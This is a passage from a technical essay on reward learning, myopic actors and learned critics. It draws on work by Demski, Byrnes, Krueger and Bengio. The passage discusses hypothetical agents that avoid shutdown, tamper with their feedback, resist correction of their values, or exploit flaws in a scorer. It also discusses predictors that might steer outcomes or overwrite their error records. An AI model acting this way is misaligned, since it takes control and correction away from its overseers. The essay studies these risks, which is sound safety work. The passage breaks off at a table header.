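### Getting stuck on the means

Later work on reward learning allows a more exact test of the claim about small errors. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards that slightly confuse the means to a goal with the goal itself. Their example has three states, and the agent can choose to move or stay:

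- In the common state the reward is 0, and moving succeeds only with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, the agent gets to the stepping stone.
- On the stepping stone the reward is −1, and moving leads to the goal.
- At the goal the reward is a large number M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

The aim is a high average reward per step. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves earns −1 + 100 = 99 per round. A round takes 102 steps on average, so the agent earns about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays on the stepping stone earns −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

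The long-run values look very different from the rewards. If the common state has a value of 0, the stepping stone has a value of about 97 and the goal about 99, because reaching the stepping stone is the hard part. Marklund and colleagues define a confused reward as a mixture of reward and value:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

They also allow rescaling and adding a constant, neither of which changes the best policy here. With β = 0.03, the stepping stone's reward rises from −1 to about 1.9, while the goal's hardly changes. A far-sighted agent can earn about 1.9 per step by staying on the stepping stone, but only about 1.0 by going around, so it stays. A β of just over 0.02 is enough to make it stay. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the worst policy the best one under r̂.

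A one-step actor, by contrast, compares only the scores of the states it might enter next. On the stepping stone, staying scores 1.9 and moving on scores almost 100, so it moves on. The table extends the calculation to other scores.

| Optimizer | Score | Behaviour | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted | True reward | Keeps going around | 0.97 |
| Far-sighted | Reward with 3% value mixed in | Stays on the stepping stone | −1 |
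| Far-sighted | Value alone | Stays on the stepping stone | −1 |
| One-step | True reward | Never leaves the common state | 0 |
| One-step | Reward with 3% value mixed in | Keeps going around | 0.97 |
| One-step | Value alone | Keeps going around | 0.97 |
| One-step | Values of a critic fitted to the 3% mixture | Stays on the stepping stone | −1 |

Pure value is a disastrous reward for the far-sighted agent, because the agent collects the stepping stone's 97 again and again. It is an ideal score for the one-step actor, which picks the 99 because it is higher. Shah was right that a short horizon helps with this kind of error.

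In the last row, designers put a critic between the confused reward and the actor. The critic adds up the mixed rewards over the long run, as a far-sighted agent would, and values the stepping stone at about 194, the goal at about 98, and the common state again at 0. The actor still looks only one step ahead, but it now stays on the stepping stone.

Such mixtures can easily arise when a program learns a reward from people's choices. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot on a grid with a treasure in one corner. Given two short paths that don't reach the treasure, people will prefer the one that gets closer, but most methods assume that people compare only the rewards within the paths, which would make them indifferent. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also weigh the value of where a path ends, and compare single moves from the same state, a standard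 method can learn the value function, up to a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, a far-sighted agent trained on the result then gets the worst possible reward whenever M exceeds about 1.01, so this can happen even if the goal isn't especially valuable.

Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the agent can rarely return to the valuable goal but can easily linger at a step on the way. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward climbed the ladder towards a key and stayed on the top rung. They also describe a hypothetical agent whose users want it to shut down. If the learned reward favors steps towards shutdown, the agent may stay switched on to keep taking them. It would then avoid shutdown for its own sake, without needing power for anything else.

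### Mistaking advantage for reward

An advantage compares an action with the best one available, so it doesn't reward staying put. On the stepping stone, the advantage is 0 for moving on and about −2 for staying. A far-sighted agent that adds up exact advantages therefore moves on. This fits the earlier result that exact advantages leave the best policy unchanged.

Learned advantages can be wrong in a way that affects only the far-sighted agent. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change which of two equally long paths a person should prefer, so the preference data can't determine the overall level of the scores. Suppose a walker gets a reward of −1 for every step until she reaches a door. A step towards the door has an advantage of 0, and a step back has an advantage of −2 because it wastes two steps. If the learned scores are all 1.5 too high, they become 1.5 and −0.5. Each round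 trip back and forth then adds 1 to her total score, so a far-sighted walker never goes through the door. A walker who considers only the score of her next step still prefers 1.5 to −0.5 and goes straight to the door.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* tests this in 90 small gridworlds with simulated preferences. In theory, a far-sighted agent will keep going around a loop if the loop's total score is positive. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the task, even when continuing would be better. The myopic and far-sighted agents performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and the difference was in the predicted direction in 73 of them. The far-sighted agent isn't always worse, because its bias towards looping or finishing can suit the task. Training on examples that continue after the task has ended, with no further reward, brings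 the scores closer to the right level.

The same paper points out that the published methods for training ChatGPT and Llama 2 on human preferences treated each reply as a separate task, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 across the conversation. That choice is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, but makes sense if it is an advantage.

### What one step of lookahead protects against

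Small scoring errors can still mislead one-step actors. On the stepping stone, the correct scores are about 97 for staying and 99 for moving on. If an overseer overrates staying by 3 points, the actor will stay at every step for as long as the error persists.

Approval has no advantage in a general bound either. If every approval is within e of the true action value, the actor's choice is at most 2e worse than the best action, and its total loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor of the original task. A far-sighted agent whose rewards are all within e of the truth has the same bound. But approvals are sums over a long future, so they are usually much larger than rewards, and the same percentage error can do more damage. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 1% of the full range is 0.01 for a reward but 1 for an approval.

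The one-step actor's main protection is against isolated errors. A far-sighted agent will go a long way to reach a single state whose reward is far too high, whereas a single approval that is far too high affects only the decision it applies to. Ngo similarly accepted that an ordinary agent will seek out moments when it can tamper with its feedback to raise it, while a myopic one shouldn't do so systematically. But he didn't expect agents to discover tampering by accident during training. He also objected to measuring an error by the number of states it affects, because a small mistake in how the overseer forms approvals can distort many approvals.

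A learned critic spreads an isolated error to other states. Suppose the reward for one state is 10 too high, and γ is 0.99. Temporal-difference learning passes the error back from state to state, so the value twenty steps away is still about 8.2 too high if the policy goes straight to the state with the error. The one-step actor can then follow the rising values to the mistaken reward, as it would to a real one. Demski wanted a definition of myopia to exclude this kind of spreading.

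### Human overseers and outcome-trained critics

Shah's reply to the berry example depends on the overseer caring about something other than berries. A person can reject seizing the fields, however large the harvest. A critic fitted to berry counts will learn to score the seizure at 270, since nothing in its training data counts against it. Designers could add a penalty for seizing land to the reward, but Ngo pointed out that this would help just as much with an ordinary agent. In the phishing email example, a person sees no point in compressing the code, but a critic trained on profits will learn that compressed code tends to earn more.

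Turner's argument also depends on a human overseer. People judge some steps by their predicted results and others by habit or moral rules, and they may change their minds between steps. In an exchange under the 2025 post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah described an overseer who carelessly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table. The agent's next click should take it back to the previous page, and the overseer, who can see what has happened, is unlikely to repeat the mistake immediately. A critic that sees only the current page would make the same mistake every time the agent returned to that page. Temporal-difference training also pushes the critic's estimates to be consistent from step to step, so if a harmful plan leads to high reward, the scores for all its steps can rise together.

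Ngo's complaint about competitiveness, however, applies mainly to human overseers, since a critic can learn to give high scores to moves that nobody understands. A human overseer limits the agent to what a person can foresee and endorse, which makes the agent less competitive but also provides the protection Shah expected. A critic trained on outcomes removes that limit and most of the protection.

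The manipulation argument is different for a critic, because a critic that estimates a novel's sales can't be persuaded by the propaganda in it. But if propaganda increases sales, or wins over the people whose ratings count as the outcome, the critic will learn to give high scores to the opening paragraphs of propagandistic novels. It can learn this from past books in which such openings were followed by high sales or ratings, without forecasting the rest of the text in detail.

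Hubinger's distinction applies to both kinds of evaluator. An actor that scores well may be predicting the evaluator's verdict, or it may be pursuing the outcome the evaluator was meant to measure. Designers could test which by looking at cases where the evaluator is known to make a mistake. An actor that predicts verdicts should reproduce the mistake, while one that pursues the outcome should avoid it if it can recognize it.

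## Is the critic or world model itself a far-sighted agent?

Hubinger's distinction between predicting a verdict and pursuing an outcome also matters for the critic. In the camera example, the re-estimated critic gives "block camera" a score of 1.8. This score could come from knowledge, if the critic has learned that high returns tend to follow a blocked camera. It could come from search, if the critic works through possible continuations and finds the one with two boxes. Or it could come from steering, if the critic gives whatever score will bring about some outcome, whether or not the score is accurate.

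The critic would be an agent in its own right, with a reason to mislead its designers, only if it steered, meaning that it chose its outputs for their effects on the world. A tide table has knowledge, and a chess engine analysing other people's games has knowledge and search, but neither steers. Training for accurate prediction clearly produces knowledge and can produce search inside a large network, but it doesn't normally reward steering.

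### Why learning to act needs a predictor

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski argues that a system can learn to predict directly but needs predictions to learn to act. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, the outcome shows that a higher forecast would have been better. Prediction gets such corrections "for free", as Demski puts it, but acting does not. A student who watches a film and then fails an exam can't tell whether the film or something she did last month was to blame, and she never finds out how she would have done if she had studied instead.

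A system learning to act therefore has to get its corrections from a part of itself that already has them, which in an actor-critic system is the critic. Demski presents this as a conjecture and discusses two possible exceptions. Policy-gradient methods can work without a critic by reinforcing every action that came before a reward, but they learn from much noisier signals and seem to need the same situations to recur many times. Evolution learns behaviour directly from reproductive success, but an animal can't use that signal to learn within its own lifetime.

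If Demski is right, designers have to keep the acting part's goals from influencing the predictive part. As a warning, he cites learning classifier systems, which John Holland began to study in the 1970s. In these systems, small rules passed credit to one another for helping to produce good results. Some rules became parasites, gaining credit by activating useful rules without contributing anything. A critic reinforced for the rewards its scores led to, as well as for accuracy, could be corrupted in a similar way.

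Demski finds it odd that one part of the system maximizes utility and the other maximizes accuracy, which looks to him like "two different consequentialist agents". If the critic were an agent pursuing accuracy, it could also become more accurate by making the world easier to predict.

### Partial agency and the stop-gradient

Demski explains in *Partial Agency* why training usually doesn't teach a predictor to change reality to match its predictions. Changing either the prediction or reality would remove a mismatch between them, but people want the predictor to change only the prediction. Demski calls optimization that uses only some of the available routes "partial agency". He also uses the term "stop-gradient", an operation in neural-network software that makes the training program treat a quantity as fixed when calculating how to adjust the network.

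Suppose a network answers question 1 and then question 2, and a slightly worse answer to question 1 would make question 2 much easier. Training on question 1 penalizes the worse answer. Success on question 2 strengthens whichever parts of the network answered it, including parts that did nothing to make it easy. The parts that made question 2 easier take the whole penalty and get little of the benefit, so training tends to weaken them. Reinforcement learning differs because it is designed to credit earlier actions for later success.

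Temporal-difference learning contains a stop-gradient of this kind. In the exam example, an error δ of 1.1 raised the evening's value from 6 to 6.11. The update held the target fixed, so the value of a well-prepared morning stayed at 9. An update that reduced the squared error by every available route would also lower the morning's value:

V(s′) ← V(s′) − ηγδ = 9 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.1 ≈ 8.90

The student hasn't sat the exam yet, so the only reason to lower the value estimate for the morning would be to make it agree with an older estimate for the evening. The standard update holds the target fixed, so it corrects the earlier estimate towards later evidence and never the reverse.

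The critic's error also depends on the actor. If d(s) is the share of time the actor spends in state s and δ(s) is the critic's error there, the critic's average squared error is the sum of d(s)δ(s)² over all states. The critic could reduce this sum by improving its estimates, or by giving high scores to predictable states, which would lead the actor to spend its time there. The temporal-difference update includes only the first effect. It adjusts the estimate for each visited state as if the critic had no influence on which states the actor visits, so it doesn't reward the critic for steering the actor toward predictable states.

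Demski doesn't regard this as a guarantee. By chance, the parts of a network that manipulate question 2 may be the same parts that benefit from it. Training might also produce an inner optimizer, a coherent structure within the network that pursues its own goal and could receive all the credit itself. In the discussion of the post, Wei Dai suggested that the inner goal might be a low recorded error. A network with this goal would answer well until it found a way to overwrite the record. Another participant thought this unlikely, since training tends to find simple goals and this one requires a detailed model of the computer. Dai worried that with enough varied training data, the simpler goals would eventually do worse.

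### Estimates that make themselves true

A critic can influence the world without any incentive to do so. Its scores change what the actor does, which changes the data the critic learns from. If a robot's critic wrongly rates a bridge as dangerous, the robot never crosses it, and the estimate stays wrong. More exploration corrects this kind of error, because the critic then gets data about the bridge.

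Exploration helps less when people react to the score itself. Suppose a company publishes its critic's estimate of each project's chance of success, and staff abandon any project rated below 50%. Projects succeed 80% of the time if the staff stay and 1% of the time if they leave. An estimate of 80% is then accurate, and so is an estimate of 1%. Training on the company's records will move the critic's estimate up to 80% if it starts at 60%, and down to 1% if it starts at 40%.

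Both estimates are accurate, but the expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the higher one and 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.01 for the lower one. A predictor that chose its output to minimize expected error would therefore publish 1% and ruin the project. Making it myopic wouldn't help, because the low error comes in the same step as the prediction. Demski observes in *IID vs Myopia* that even an agent that cares only about its next reward can choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. If training only adjusts a critic's estimates towards past results, the critic doesn't make this choice, but it can still end up at the harmful estimate by accident.

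In a comment on that post, Hubinger wrote that he wasn't very worried about self-fulfilling predictions as long as nothing selects them for a hostile purpose. He wanted a model whose objective concerns only its output, not the output's consequences. Demski worried that any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs by scoring each output on its expected consequences. Hubinger agreed, and restricted his proposal to objectives that don't depend on those consequences.

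A myopic actor with a learned critic is an example of Demski's rewriting. The action value Q(s, a) turns a goal about the distant future into a score for the next output, so the actor fails Hubinger's condition however short its horizon is. The critic can still meet the condition, because its training scores how closely its output matches a target, not what the output will cause.

### Which learners reveal the incentive

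Krueger and colleagues tested whether predictors learn to manipulate their own data. Besides the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its previous move, they built a test with no actions. The learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number has no variance in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. That guess adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but reduces a later one. A learner passes if it keeps guessing zero.

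| Learning method | Prediction test | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient training on the current round | Passed | Passed |
| Q-learning with γ = 0 | – | Failed in 3 of 5 runs |
| Population-based outer loop, large populations | Often failed | Often failed |
| Outer loop that adds up rewards over several rounds | – | Failed |
| Population-based outer loop, learners moved between environments | Mostly passed | Mostly passed |

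The population-based loop, which copies the best learners over the worst, failed even when it compared learners after every round, so a longer horizon can't explain the failure. Krueger and colleagues suspect that the loop exploited a correlation: an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it is collecting the benefit when the learners are compared. To check this, they tried an outer loop that just adds up rewards, and it failed only when the sum covered more than one round.

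A critic trained by temporal differences on a fixed policy's experience resembles the learners that passed. Its developers could remove that resemblance without changing the update rule. If they trained twenty critics, let each guide an actor for a month, and kept the one with the smallest prediction error, they would favour critics that had led their actors into predictable situations.

Good behaviour in a weak predictor is also poor evidence that a strong one will behave well. In the simulated news recommender, the outer loop increased the drift in users' interests only for recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate recommenders trained with the loop caused less drift than those trained without it.

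### Search inside a single network

A network can do something like search within a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied the Leela chess network without its external search program. On difficult puzzles, the network's internal activity represented later moves in the correct solution. Interfering with the activity at the squares of those moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of the current move. The experiments followed one line of play at a time, so they couldn't show whether the network compares several lines, which is what people usually mean by search.

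Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the same kind of network considers several possible sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although its look-ahead varies greatly from position to position. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles on which Leela seems to find the right move and then lose it, and concluded that learned preferences about what good moves look like can override the result of the look-ahead.

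Chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly, but similar planning appeared in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had never been taught to predict the next state. They found plans in its internal activity, watched them form, and changed the agent's behaviour by altering them. The agent's method resembled a search from both ends of the problem at once. It also solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute before acting, as one would expect of a planner. The ability to benefit from extra time emerged during training at about the same time as the plans.

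All of these results concern networks that choose moves, and none of them shows search in a value network. But predicting a game's result is much the same problem as choosing a move. Whether a queen sacrifice gives a 95% or a 5% chance of winning may depend on an exact sequence of six replies, and a network that can follow the sequence will predict the result better. Many systems also use one shared network for the actor and the critic, so any look-ahead that training produces is available to both. A large critic may therefore do more than store totals from past episodes.

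Search in a critic would still differ from steering the actor. The Sokoban agent searches for a plan and then carries it out, whereas a value network that finds the best line in a chess position uses it to make a prediction. The network would be steering only if it chose which score to report based on what each score would cause the actor to do, and training for accuracy doesn't reward that.

### World models and the choice among futures

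The difference between predicting and preferring is easier to see in world models. In the camera example, a perfect world model predicts that blocking the camera leads to two boxes in the hole and that delivering at once leads to one, but it has no preference between these futures. A planner that ranks them by the number of boxes can use the predictions to carry out the hack, while a planner that ranks them by whether the designers would object can use the same predictions to avoid it.

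A critic combines the prediction and the ranking in one number. Its score of 1.8 for blocking the camera already includes the decision to count boxes, so an actor can use the critic without being given any further goal. This doesn't make the critic an agent, since it would give the same score if nobody acted on it. But adding a step that picks the action with the highest score is enough to make the whole system an agent.

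### Byrnes's threat model

Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes described such a system in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021). He expects advanced AI to consist of a world model, a planner and a learned value function. The planner proposes plans, the world model predicts where they lead, and the value function determines whether the result is desirable. A reward calculation written by the designers keeps correcting the value function while the AI is in use. This AI makes far-sighted plans by design, so it is clearly an agent, but its goals come from the current value function and not directly from the reward.

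In this design, the value function assigns values to concepts in the world model, including abstract ones. If the AI values inventing a better microscope and realizes that a smaller laser would help, "inventing a smaller laser" has to acquire value too. Byrnes sees several ways for the values to depart from what the designers intended:

- The rewards may fit more than one goal. A penalty for lying looks the same in the data as a penalty for getting caught.
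- The system may give credit to the wrong cause, as when a woman on a date took the first symptoms of flu for love.
- The AI's understanding may change. An AI that wants to do "what the programmer wants" may later learn that the programmer has contradictory wants.
- The AI may interfere with its own training signal to preserve its present values, much as people put their phones in another room to stop themselves from checking Facebook.

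Byrnes also worries that an AI will come to value a means as an end. For example, an AI meant to help a programmer who cares about climate change may come to value solving climate change for its own sake, and then resist when the programmer tries to stop it. A far-sighted planner makes this more dangerous because it can protect a mistaken value by inventing strategies that never occurred in training. A one-step actor would protect its critic from correction only if the critic already rated that action highly.

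Demski objected to one part of this argument, Byrnes's claim that the value function and the reward function are bound to be misaligned because they take different inputs. Demski answered that nobody wants them to be equal. If an agent gets reward for being high up, the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. Demski said the right test is whether the values solve Bellman's equation for the given reward and world model, and Byrnes accepted the correction. Demski later suggested that a safe value function would also need to avoid catastrophic errors, since good predictions on average aren't enough.

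Their exchange also covered whether foresight comes from the planner or the value function. Byrnes gave the example of putting on his shoes to go and buy candy. At first he does it because he pictures himself eating candy ten minutes later, so the planner supplies the foresight and the value function only has to judge the candy. After many trips, putting on the shoes feels worthwhile by itself because the value function has stored the result. Byrnes thought most of the extreme risk comes from explicit planning. A one-step actor with a critic relies entirely on foresight stored in the value function, unless the critic searches internally.

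Byrnes and Demski disagreed about whether the value function would keep learning during use. Byrnes considered this unavoidable, while Demski pointed out that developers mostly train systems in advance. Continued learning could help as well as harm. Byrnes has since argued that if a value function wrongly favours some plan, the agent will usually try the plan, get a poor reward and correct the mistake. This fails if the plan does irreversible damage, or if the mistake leads the agent to avoid the experience that would correct it, like the robot that never crosses the bridge.

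### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to build a powerful predictor that isn't an agent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) summarizes the original plan for his Scientist AI, in which developers train a world model and an inference machine from scratch to weigh competing theories. The system could help with research and serve as a guardrail for other AI systems, however they were built.

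The most detailed safety argument comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of evidence. To keep it from copying the goals of the people whose writing it learns from, they record most text as something that someone claimed. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company states that its product is safe. The evidence records only that the company said this, and the Predictor must separately estimate how likely it is that the product is safe.

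The central requirement is "consequence-invariant" training, which never rewards or selects a Predictor for what happens when people use its predictions. The Predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but those effects can't influence the current training run. Developers also can't choose among saved versions by their accuracy after deployment, which is the kind of selection that revealed hidden incentives in experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

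An ordinary co-trained critic breaks this rule because training fits it to experience that its own scores helped produce. A frozen critic fitted to a fixed dataset comes much closer to following it. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add later observations to the dataset for the next training run. Even their Predictor can therefore influence its successors' data, but no run rewards it for doing so.

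Bengio and colleagues then bound the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones at any given level of training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If one in a billion were dangerous and training raised the share at most a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented, and the paper doesn't measure R or C in a real system. It argues that R should be small because the only harms in scope require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and that C should be small because training contains no signal that favours harmful consequences. The bound doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or people's misuse of an accurate Predictor.

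The proposal also addresses self-fulfilling predictions. The Predictor estimates what would happen if the system published a given answer. For the company's projects, it would find that either 80% or 1% would come true if published. The surrounding program, called the scaffold, then chooses between them by written criteria such as safety. Something has to make that choice, and the design moves it out of the network into code that people can read.

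Scientist AI is still at an early stage. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described it in November 2026 as still being built, and the safety paper specifies what the program that labels the evidence must do but doesn't supply a finished one. Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from donors to develop the system, according to Be Giant. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership.

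### Adding an actor

A predictor that isn't an agent can become part of one. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agentic scaffold proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. Bengio and colleagues use such forecasts to veto proposed actions, not to search for plans. Their guardrail compares the log-odds of a specified harm, log(p/(1 − p)), with and without the action, and blocks the action if it raises the log-odds by more than a threshold. For example, an action that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 3% raises the log-odds by about 1.1.

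The same Predictor can also serve as a far-sighted critic. A scaffold could list a thousand possible actions, use the Predictor to estimate each one's probability of achieving a goal next year, and take the action with the highest probability. The scaffold would search only one step ahead, like a myopic actor, but the combined system would be an agent pursuing a goal a year away. This is true even if the Predictor has no goals and its answers are honest. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent such uses, and leave the safety of agentic scaffolds out of their argument.

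In Ngo's berry example, an honest Predictor would forecast that seizing the neighbours' fields yields 270 berries and almost certainly harms the neighbours. A scaffold that used only the berry forecast would still seize the fields, so the separation doesn't prevent the seizure by itself. A scaffold that also used the forecast of harm to other people could block it, but a critic trained on berry counts can't provide that forecast.

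## What happens when an actor is trained against an imperfect critic?

An honest forecast can still be wrong, and because an actor picks the action with the highest score, it tends to pick actions that its critic overrates. Training strengthens this tendency, because it tries many actions and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and the critic scores each with an independent error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Although each score is right on average, the highest of the ten tends to be too high, because an action usually comes first by having a large positive error. The top score averages about 1.54 with ten actions and about 2.5 with a hundred. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this bias the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture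 Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives it from the fact that if one score falls below v with probability F(v), all n scores fall below v with probability F(v)ⁿ. That probability shrinks as n grows, so the top score tends to rise.

Overrating does no harm in this example, since every action is equally good. But suppose there is also an action that is truly worth 2 and that the critic scores correctly. The actor then picks a worthless action about 21% of the time if there are ten of them with noisy scores, and 90% of the time if there are a hundred. More options make the actor's choices worse here, and an agent that writes emails or code has an enormous number of options.

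Errors that all actions share are harmless because they don't change the ranking. For other errors, Smith and Winkler recommend moving noisy scores towards the values expected beforehand. If the true values of the doubtful actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, their scores should be cut to a fifth. A top score of 2.5 then becomes 0.5, and the actor chooses the action worth 2 instead. Ben-Haim points out that these distributions are hard to know.

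The same bias can get into the critic. Q-learning builds the target for each action value from the highest score in the next state, so an overestimate there carries into the target for the previous state. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the effect for n equally good actions with errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. Each update overestimates by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, or about two thirds of ε for five actions. In a simulated robot task where no true value could exceed 1, some of their networks learned values that were too high by 10 or more.

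A critic that evaluates a fixed policy avoids this feedback, because its targets use the policy's own next action instead of the highest-scoring one. Another remedy is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a pair in SAC (soft actor-critic), a widely used algorithm for continuous control.

### Small errors over long tasks

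Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved in 1994 that small errors can't cause unlimited losses. If all of a critic's state values are within ε of the optimal values V*, an actor that always picks the best-looking action loses at most

2γε / (1 − γ)

compared with the best possible policy. To see why, take the state where the actor loses most, and call that loss L. The actor may choose a worse action there if the critic overrates the state it leads to by ε and underrates the better alternative by ε. After discounting, this mistake costs at most 2γε. From the next state on, the actor again loses at most L, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

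With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.98, or 198 times the error. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.18. An actor's loss can come close to the bound in the first case. Suppose finishing a task gives a reward of 0 and waiting gives −0.0197 per step. The waiting and finished states both have a true value of 0, but the critic values them at 0.01 and −0.01. Waiting then scores −0.0197 + 0.99 × 0.01 = −0.0098, while finishing scores 0 + 0.99 × (−0.01) = −0.0099. The actor waits, and since it faces the same choice at every step, it waits forever. Its discounted losses add up to 1.97.

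Whether a loss of 1.98 matters depends on the task. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, the return can be as high as 100, and the loss is about 2% of that maximum. If the only reward is a 1 for finishing the task, no return can exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Many tasks for language-model agents give a reward only for finishing.

A lower discount factor improves the bound but not necessarily the behaviour. Singh and Yee warn that a policy can lose little discounted reward and still be far from succeeding. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is 50 steps away has a value of only 0.005, so a critic with errors of 0.01 may fail to distinguish walking towards it from never arriving. Thrun and Schwartz analysed a goal 60 steps away with five actions per step. No discount factor makes the first two values on the path differ by more than about 0.006. Under their worst-case assumptions,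 Q-learning should fail unless errors stay below about 0.0094.

Designers also can't measure ε directly, because that would require knowing V*, but they can measure how far the critic's values violate Bellman's equation. If the largest violation is δ, the loss is at most 2γδ/(1 − γ)², according to the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss*. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 198, nearly twice the highest possible return when rewards are at most 1 per step.

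### How well critics rank an agent's actions

These bounds describe the worst case. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) measured how well an actual critic guides a language-model agent. The critic came from PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard actor-critic method, and the tasks were household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based world, and purchases in WebShop, a simulated shop. From the same point in a task, they sampled several actions and ran the agent to the end of the task several times after each one. They then checked whether the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the average results. The critic scored each action as r + γV(s′), which is exactly what a one-step actor would maximize.

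The ranking was less accurate when more steps remained. In the third of cases furthest from the end, its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy improved unevenly during training, while the critic's prediction error fell and then rose.

Part of this decline may come from how the critic is tested. Early actions often make little difference to the result, and a few continuations can't measure a small difference reliably. If one action leads to success 55% of the time and another 50%, eight continuations of each rank them correctly only about 60% of the time, ignoring ties. Even a perfect critic would agree with the measured order only slightly more often than chance. But a one-step actor has the same difficulty, because it must choose between these actions by their scores.

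Liu and colleagues' remedy, SCALE, gives the critic a second output, which predicts the probability that the agent will complete the task. An action gets credit if this probability rises afterwards, and the credit has less weight when recent predictions have been poor. The researchers also ran ablations, removing or replacing one component at a time, which show how much performance depends on looking beyond the next score. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on a function-calling test (BFCL-v4) and a test with simulated apps (AppWorld).

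| Training method | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.25 | 26.68 |
| SCALE, success credit from the next step only | 39.75 | 31.14 |
| SCALE without reliability weighting | 48.00 | 45.83 |
| Full SCALE | 51.75 | 49.12 |

Full SCALE adds up later changes in the predicted probability, ending with the actual result. When credit came only from the next change, most of the gain over PPO disappeared. This is only a partial test of a myopic actor, because the other part of the training signal still used later rewards, but it suggests that a myopic actor with a critic of this quality would lose much of the benefit.

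In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that a better critic doesn't always produce a better actor. They trained agents to work in a Linux terminal on tasks that can take more than 300 tool calls, with a critic as large as the actor. They measured the critic by its explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than a constant, and negative for worse ones. In early runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, they raised the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the actor's. Explained variance rose from −39 to 0.11, but the actor's reward stayed flat.

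Yang and colleagues concluded that the tasks and their reward needed work. If an agent gets 0 for every failed attempt at a hard task, a critic that predicts the 0 perfectly still can't show which attempts came closer to success. For the main run, with a 122-billion-parameter model, they rewarded the agent for the number of automatic tests its work passed, and trained the critic in advance. The critic's explained variance settled between 0.71 and 0.86, and the share of tasks solved on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. Because the runs differed in several ways, this improvement can't be credited to the critic alone.

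The T1 critic is also only a baseline, so its errors add noise but don't change which action is best. If a myopic actor uses the critic as its score, the critic's errors can change which action scores highest. High explained variance may not prevent this. If 80% of the variation in results comes from some tasks being easier than others, a critic that only predicts each task's average result can reach an explained variance of 0.8 while giving every action within a task the same score.

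More data won't correct every error. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) gives an example where no one can tell from the records whether an action helps or hurts. Suppose an agent restarts a server whenever it sees a warning light, and things always go well. If the critic's records leave out the light, they fit two explanations equally well. Restarting may always be safe and sometimes necessary, or leaving the server alone may always be safe and restarting it sometimes harmful. Zhang therefore treats critics and step-level reward models as proxies unless someone has checked them against suitable continuations or interventions.

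### When training finds the scorer's mistakes

Random errors in a critic make the actor less effective, but training can exploit systematic ones. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) summarizes an early result from Gao and colleagues, who found in 2023 that training a model against a fixed learned reward can eventually reduce the model's true performance.

A small calculation shows how performance can improve and then get worse. Suppose a scorer rates ordinary answers exactly, and their true worth has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One answer in a thousand triggers a flaw in the scorer, which gives it 10 although its true worth is −3. A system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

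| Answers tried | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true worth |
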